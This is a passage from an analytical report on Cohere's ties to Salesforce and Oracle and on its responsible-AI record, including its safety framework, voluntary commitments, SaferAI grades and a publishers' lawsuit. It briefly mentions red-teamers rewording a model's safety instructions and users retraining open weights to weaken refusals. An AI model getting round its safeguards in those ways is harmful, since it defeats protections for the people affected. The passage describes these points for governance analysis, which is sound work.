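Bedrock has since become a poor way to get Cohere's language models. As of May 2026, AWS's *Cohere* page listed the two Command R models and four models for search, but none from the newer Command A family. Amazon withdrew Command R on 19 August 2026, and requests to it now fail, according to AWS's *Command R* page.

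The Open Connector is more promising. A customer can download Command A+, and common software for running such models already accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so connecting it should take little adaptation. The customer would have to supply the GPUs and keep the connection working. The Cohere model could then write text for an agent on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, but the engine that decides the agent's next step would by default run on a model from Salesforce's own options. Customers can connect any other developer's model the same way, so Salesforce's investment gives Cohere no advantage here.

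Cohere's clearest presence in Salesforce's products is its Slack app. Users can ask it to summarise a thread or answer questions from company documents. In September 2024, *Slack Brings Agents, Purpose-Built AI, and CRM Data* (2024) listed Cohere's assistant as already available in Slack's marketplace and Anthropic's as coming soon. James Lancaster, a Slack vice-president, praised the app in Cohere's announcement (2024). As of July 2026, its Slack listing still labelled it a beta. Each customer decides whether to install the app, so Cohere offers it through Salesforce's marketplace rather than as a supplier to Salesforce.

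Cohere's *Power workplace productivity* page also shows Salesforce's logo under the heading "Organizations that trust us". This is weak evidence that Salesforce uses Cohere's models, since the heading could equally describe an investor or partner.

In 2024 Salesforce AI Research presented SFR-RAG, a model with 9 billion parameters for answering questions from retrieved documents, and reported that it outperformed Cohere's Command R+, which has 104 billion. Developers tend to pick tests that suit their own models, and both models are now old. But the result suggests that Salesforce thought it could match Cohere in Cohere's main field with a much smaller model.

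### How Anthropic got further with the same start

The same Salesforce fund invested in Anthropic and Cohere in the same month, and Salesforce named the two together in the AI Cloud announcement. By October 2025, Anthropic was the first outside developer that Salesforce had fully integrated into its trust layer, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce expands OpenAI, Anthropic partnerships, eyes Agentforce everywhere*. All of Claude's traffic stayed inside Salesforce's private cloud, and Salesforce promoted Claude to regulated industries, the customers Cohere also favours. The wealth-management arm of RBC was an early user, and the bank had also been among the first to try Cohere's North.

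Salesforce and Anthropic have since become closer. Salesforce (2026) announced in August that Claude was the default model for Slack and for two Agentforce products, Vibes and Coworker. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce is putting Claude at the centre of its products*, reported that Salesforce expected to spend about $300 million on Anthropic's models in 2026. Stan also described Claude as the default across Agentforce, which goes further than Salesforce's announcement. In September, Salesforce's documentation still described the standard option for agents as a mix of models that included GPT-4o.

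Salesforce Ventures invested in both Cohere and Anthropic, so the investment cannot explain why Salesforce favoured Anthropic's Claude. Claude's quality is an obvious possible reason. Another is that private deployment, Cohere's main selling point, is less useful inside Salesforce. A company that uses Salesforce already keeps its customer records in someone else's cloud and mainly needs the model to run there too, which Bedrock made possible with Claude.

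### Oracle built Cohere into its products

Oracle invested in Cohere's Series C alongside Salesforce Ventures and has used its models much more visibly. Oracle's *Which large language models (LLMs) are currently used or supported* lists Cohere among three examples of developers whose models are used in its Fusion business applications. Programmers who extend NetSuite, Oracle's accounting and business-management software, can use Cohere's Command A or an open-weight OpenAI model, according to Oracle's *Model Parameter Values by LLM*. Oracle's *Select Large Language Model* lists Cohere's Command R as the default in Siebel, customer-relationship software that competes directly with Salesforce's.

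The difference probably has much to do with what the two companies sell. Oracle rents out computing, and its cloud also hosts Command A Reasoning, so it can earn money whenever a customer runs a Cohere model there. Salesforce has no such business, as Hemmadi (2023) pointed out in *Salesforce invests in Toronto’s Cohere, adds ChatGPT to CRM platform* when the fund launched. Salesforce pays for computing when customers use a managed model, so it has more reason to keep the list short and choose models that many customers want.

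### North competes with Agentforce and Slack

A further complication is that Cohere has its own agent platform, North. According to BetaKit's *Cohere launches customizable enterprise AI workspace platform North*, it offers agents for customer support, HR, finance and IT, and one of its advertised uses is searching Slack and summarising the messages. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a sales team can also have North copy new deal details into its customer-relationship system.

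A company could use North this way and keep paying for Salesforce, but its employees would give their instructions to Cohere's product, and Salesforce wants them to use its own. In July 2026 it gave Slackbot, its assistant in Slack, access to its entire platform. SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce enhances Slackbot with connectors to the entire platform ecosystem* (2026) quotes a Slack executive saying that users can do anything in Salesforce "just by asking." If Salesforce promoted Cohere to its customers, it would strengthen a company that wants their employees to use North instead.

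This conflict does not fully explain Cohere's absence, because Salesforce has accepted the same risk with Anthropic. Their August 2026 partnership began with a plug-in that lets salespeople update their Salesforce records from inside Claude. Salesforce evidently thinks Claude is popular enough to justify the risk. It would have less reason to take it for North, which has far fewer users.

### Supply, hedge or financial investment

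Salesforce Ventures may have invested to secure a supply of models for its parent company, Salesforce, to keep Salesforce from depending on one developer, or to make money. It may have had more than one of these motives, and their relative importance may have changed between 2023 and 2025.

The early statements support the supply explanation. Gomez expected to bring Cohere's technology to Salesforce's customers, and AI Cloud seemed to provide a way to do so. But neither company has announced a supply agreement, and there is little public evidence that the investment has helped Salesforce obtain models. In its June 2023 post, Salesforce Ventures said only that it wanted to "strengthen the relationship between our two companies". Salesforce also did not need to invest in a company to use its models. When it launched the fund, it was already adding OpenAI's technology to its products, though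 OpenAI was not among the fund's first four investments.

Hedging better explains Salesforce's choices in 2023. Salesforce was starting to build on OpenAI, which was close to Microsoft, a Salesforce competitor. Investing in both Cohere and Anthropic gave it a connection to two alternatives. Cohere was also attractive because it was independent of the large cloud companies, and Hemmadi reported that Gomez had warned in February 2023 of "becoming beholden to them". A hedge can be worthwhile even if the buyer never needs it, so the lack of Cohere models on Salesforce's list doesn't count against this explanation.

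Owning shares in Cohere does little to protect Salesforce from depending on one model developer. As far as outsiders know, the shares give Salesforce no right to use Cohere's models, and it could buy access without them. Being able to switch between developers protects Salesforce much more directly. Its heavy use of Claude has since created a new dependence, and Cohere's models are too far behind the best to replace Claude easily.

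The financial explanation fits the later evidence best. Salesforce Ventures had expected model developers to become valuable, and Cohere's valuation has risen steeply since 2023, but that rise doesn't show what the investors wanted at the time. Their decision to invest again in August 2025 is better evidence. It came two years after the AI Cloud announcement, when Salesforce was about to give Anthropic the place inside its trust boundary that it had once described for both Anthropic and Cohere. If Salesforce Ventures had mainly wanted Cohere's models for Salesforce, it would have had good reason to stop investing.

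## What "responsible AI" meant for the investment

When Salesforce Ventures launched its generative AI fund in March 2023, it promised to "spark the development of responsible generative AI". According to Salesforce (2023), the fund's first four companies had all shown that they could change business software "using responsible and trusted development processes". Salesforce did not describe those processes or explain how it had assessed them.

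### What Salesforce published about its judgement

The announcement referred readers to Salesforce's five guidelines for developing generative AI, but Salesforce did not say whether it had measured Cohere against them. In its June 2023 post on the investment, Salesforce wrote that its checks had strengthened its belief in Cohere's "technical and commercial potential" and its trust in the company's leaders. It also praised Cohere's attention to privacy and data security. The post's only test result related to responsibility is the fairness score from Stanford's benchmarks.

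Paul Drews, managing partner of Salesforce Ventures, said in 2024 that it was "critically important" to back companies that innovate ethically, according to ITPro's *“Values drive value” for Salesforce Ventures as AI investment ramps up*. The main reason he gave was that corporate technology chiefs wanted AI that was secure, compliant and trusted. He gave Anthropic as his example of a company whose values matched Salesforce's.

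When Salesforce expanded the fund in 2024, it said that it offers start-ups access to its Office of Ethical and Humane Use after investing in them. The office reviews Salesforce's own products. Salesforce's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes how the office's staff study a product's uses, technology and intended audience, list the ways it could do harm, and estimate each risk before and after safeguards. Salesforce has not said that it puts start-ups through the same review.

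The fund announcements from 2023, 2024 and 2025 include no criteria for responsibility, no safety conditions on the money, and no provision for auditing the companies afterwards. The private investment contracts may include some of these, but outsiders cannot tell what would have made a company fail to qualify as responsible, or whether any company did fail.

Salesforce Ventures had little to measure Cohere against in March 2023. No AI developer had published a frontier safety framework, a policy for finding and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first to September of that year. By August 2025, when Salesforce Ventures invested again, Cohere had signed two sets of government-backed commitments and published its own framework. Salesforce Ventures could have measured Cohere against all three, but in its update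 on the fund that year, Salesforce said only that it looked for founders building "secure, trustworthy AI that will deliver ROI".

### Secure data and safe models

Much of what both companies say about trust concerns data security, meaning whether an outsider can read, steal or alter a customer's information. Model safety concerns what the model does, such as whether it produces harmful text, treats groups of people unfairly or helps someone build a weapon. In its safety framework, Cohere (2025) similarly distinguishes "safe" models from "secure" systems.

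A product can do well on data security and poorly on model behaviour, or the reverse. In May 2026 Cohere announced that it had obtained FedRAMP High authorization, which lets American federal agencies use a cloud service for highly sensitive unclassified data. This is good evidence that the service protects data, but not that the model would refuse to write malware for an employee who asked. Salesforce's Einstein Trust Layer is also mostly a data-security product, although its toxicity scores concern the model's behaviour.

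Protecting customers' data can conflict with preventing misuse. When Cohere can see how customers use its models, it monitors for malicious requests and cuts off accounts that make them. Private deployment protects customers' data best, but it prevents Cohere from monitoring requests this way.

### The White House commitments

In September 2023 Cohere, Salesforce and six other companies signed a set of voluntary commitments to the White House that seven larger or better-known developers had signed in July. The companies promised to do eight things:

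- attack their own models to find weaknesses, which is called red-teaming, and let outsiders do so too
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect the parameters (weights) of unreleased models from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- publish their models' abilities and limits
- research risks to society
- apply AI to major social problems and help people understand it

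The September version covers any model more powerful than the signatory's own previous best, so it applies to each new Cohere flagship even if competitors' models are far more powerful. It has no penalties or monitoring system, and apart from the promise of public reporting, it doesn't require a company to show that it is complying.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got no point if the evidence was missing, even if it had privately kept its promise. Cohere scored 43% and Salesforce 50%. The 16 signatories averaged 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The eight that signed in September, including Cohere, averaged 45%, so Cohere's score was typical of its group.

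Four of Cohere's 13 points came by default, because its flagship models did not produce audio or images. Without those indicators it would have 9 points out of 26, or 35%. It did well on documenting what its models could do and what they should not be used for. It got no points for internal red-teaming, having a trust and safety team, or protecting model weights. Salesforce also got none for protecting weights.

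Cohere published its framework six weeks after the cut-off date, too late to count toward the company's score. The framework describes red-teaming by staff from several disciplines and especially tight limits on who can access unreleased weights. Cohere would probably score higher today, but the increase would rest on statements that outsiders cannot check.

### The Seoul commitments and Cohere's framework

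Cohere also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Cohere published its framework on 11 February 2025 and linked it to the Seoul summit in the accompanying post (Cohere, 2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025, while six others, including Mistral, had promised to but had not. But Cohere's framework sets no thresholds for severe risks, so nobody can check whether any of its models has crossed one.

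The framework has five parts: identifying risks, reducing them, testing whether the reductions worked, being transparent, and supporting outside research. Cohere identifies risks by asking how likely and how severe each harm would be in ordinary business use.

| Possible harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising CVs for hiring managers | High | High |
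| Insecure code | Writing software for company developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Misusing a writing assistant | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Requesting code for a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

Cohere rates the last two as unlikely because companies usually control what employees may do with their tools.

To reduce the risks, Cohere rebalances training data, restricts access to its systems and offers customers "Safety Modes". A bank might choose the strict mode for its whole workforce, while a publisher writing about historical atrocities could choose a looser one that permits discussion of violence. Cohere also tries to limit unnecessary refusals, partly because they can be discriminatory, for example if a model refuses to summarise non-English CVs more often than English ones.

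Cohere tests throughout development with public benchmarks and red-teaming, sometimes with outsiders such as the American standards agency NIST. Before major releases, it also hires independent testers to try to break into its software. In one exercise, red-teamers reworded the model's safety instructions to see whether it still followed them, and Cohere turned the results into a test for later versions.

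Before a launch, the team responsible for Cohere's models runs a final evaluation. The Chief Scientist then decides whether to release the model, under authority delegated by the chief executive. Cohere considers a model acceptable if it shows "no significant regressions" compared with earlier versions, and calls this its "bright line".

That rule would catch a new model that had become more toxic or easier to hack, but not one that had become dangerously capable, because a model that is better at chemistry or at breaking into computers has improved by the usual measures. The rule also does not establish that the earlier model was safe enough to serve as the standard.

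The last two parts of the framework are less distinctive. Cohere promises to publish model documentation and security information, gives researchers subsidised access to its models, and pays people who find security flaws. It also promised to update the framework, but in early December 2026 its website still described the February 2025 document as the first published version.

### Likely harms before catastrophic ones

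Most other frameworks focus on catastrophes, such as a model helping terrorists make a biological weapon or escaping human control. Cohere argues that research on these dangers is too immature to guide release decisions. Its main example is biological weapons. It says existing studies look at access to information but neglect the other steps an attacker would need to complete, and that they do not systematically compare language models with other sources, such as an internet search. Harms like discriminatory hiring, by contrast, have been studied extensively and are affecting people now.

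Gomez had made a similar case before the framework existed. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that long-term risks deserved study, but that in public policy, existential risk distracted from more tangible and immediate dangers.

Cohere has a reasonable point about priorities. A company whose customers use its models to screen CVs should test for discrimination, and a framework devoted to bioweapons could easily leave that out. But a danger can be large even when the evidence about it is weak. Stelling and colleagues also criticise Cohere for not saying what would change its mind. The framework gives no test result or finding that would lead Cohere to consider catastrophic misuse when deciding whether to release a model. It also describes research as of February 2025, several generations of models ago.

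Open weights make the problem harder. Cohere's low likelihood ratings for malware and abuse material depend on employers controlling their staff, but anyone can download Command A+ and run it without an employer's oversight. Cohere cannot see that person's prompts or revoke their access, and a skilled user can retrain the model to weaken its refusals. Cohere writes that the same models in a consumer chatbot would have "a different risk profile". The same must be true of a model running on a private individual's machine, but the framework does not discuss releasing weights.

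Cohere's published answer is its general argument that evidence of catastrophic misuse is too thin. It could make the stronger argument that Command A+ is well behind the best open-weight models, so a criminal gains little from having it. This is probably true now, but it would stop being true if Cohere caught up, which is presumably one purpose of raising billions of dollars. Stelling and colleagues also warn that if each developer judges its risks relative to its competitors', standards could fall across the industry.

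### How Cohere's framework scored

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the research organisation SaferAI, graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and gave equal weight in the total to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Cohere scored 8%, the lowest of the twelve.

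| Framework | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (highest) | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

The graders credited Cohere with naming the person who decides on releases, monitoring its security controls and sharing information. They marked it down for having no risk thresholds and describing almost no independent oversight, such as a board committee or internal audit.

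The grades are based on documents rather than practice, so a careful company that wrote little would score badly. Many of the criteria are also based on the assumption that a framework should set thresholds for severe risks. Cohere decided against doing so, and some of its low score reflects that disagreement. Naver, at 10%, and Magic, at 11%, are too close to Cohere for the exact order to mean much. The governance grade is harder to excuse, because independent oversight would be just as useful for preventing discrimination as catastrophe.

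Cohere's published safety results follow the same priorities. It tests new versions on BOLD, a benchmark for bias in what a model writes about different groups of people. Wang and colleagues found that the documentation for Command R, Cohere's flagship in 2024, covered toxicity and bias but included no tests for severe risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons. In June 2026, Cohere's page on responsible use still had sections on safety benchmarks, toxicity and bias, according to a copy at ConductAtlas (2026).

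### The publishers' lawsuit

Responsible development also includes how a company gets its training data. On 13 February 2025, a group of news and magazine publishers sued Cohere over this in federal court in New York. The 14 plaintiffs include Condé Nast, The Atlantic, Forbes and The Guardian, according to Tobitt (2025), in *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere*.

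The publishers claim that Cohere copied their articles to train its models and that it crawls their websites to answer users' questions in real time, a form of RAG. They say the answers also infringe copyright, including summaries detailed enough to replace the original article, and that Cohere is liable for infringement by its users. They also bring trademark claims, because Cohere's models allegedly invented articles and presented them under the publishers' names.

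Cohere denies the allegations. In May 2025 it asked the court to dismiss part of the case, arguing that the publishers had done little more than suggest what a language model could do (MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Court To Deny Cohere's Motion To Dismiss Copyright Case*). It did not challenge the claims about training and real-time crawling at that stage, according to the News/Media Alliance, the publishers' trade body.

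Judge Colleen McMahon rejected Cohere's request in full on 13 November 2025. She found that the publishers had plausibly alleged infringement through "substitutive summaries", as well as secondary infringement and trademark violations (Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025)). At this stage a judge asks only whether the claims would succeed if the alleged facts were true, so the ruling does not mean Cohere broke the law.

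The two sides have since been exchanging evidence. In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to give Cohere their policies on using AI in their own newsrooms (Weld, 2026, *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*). No ruling on whether Cohere infringed had appeared by early December. The claims about news summaries have little to do with a business that uses Cohere only to search its own files, but the training claim concerns the models themselves, wherever a customer runs them.
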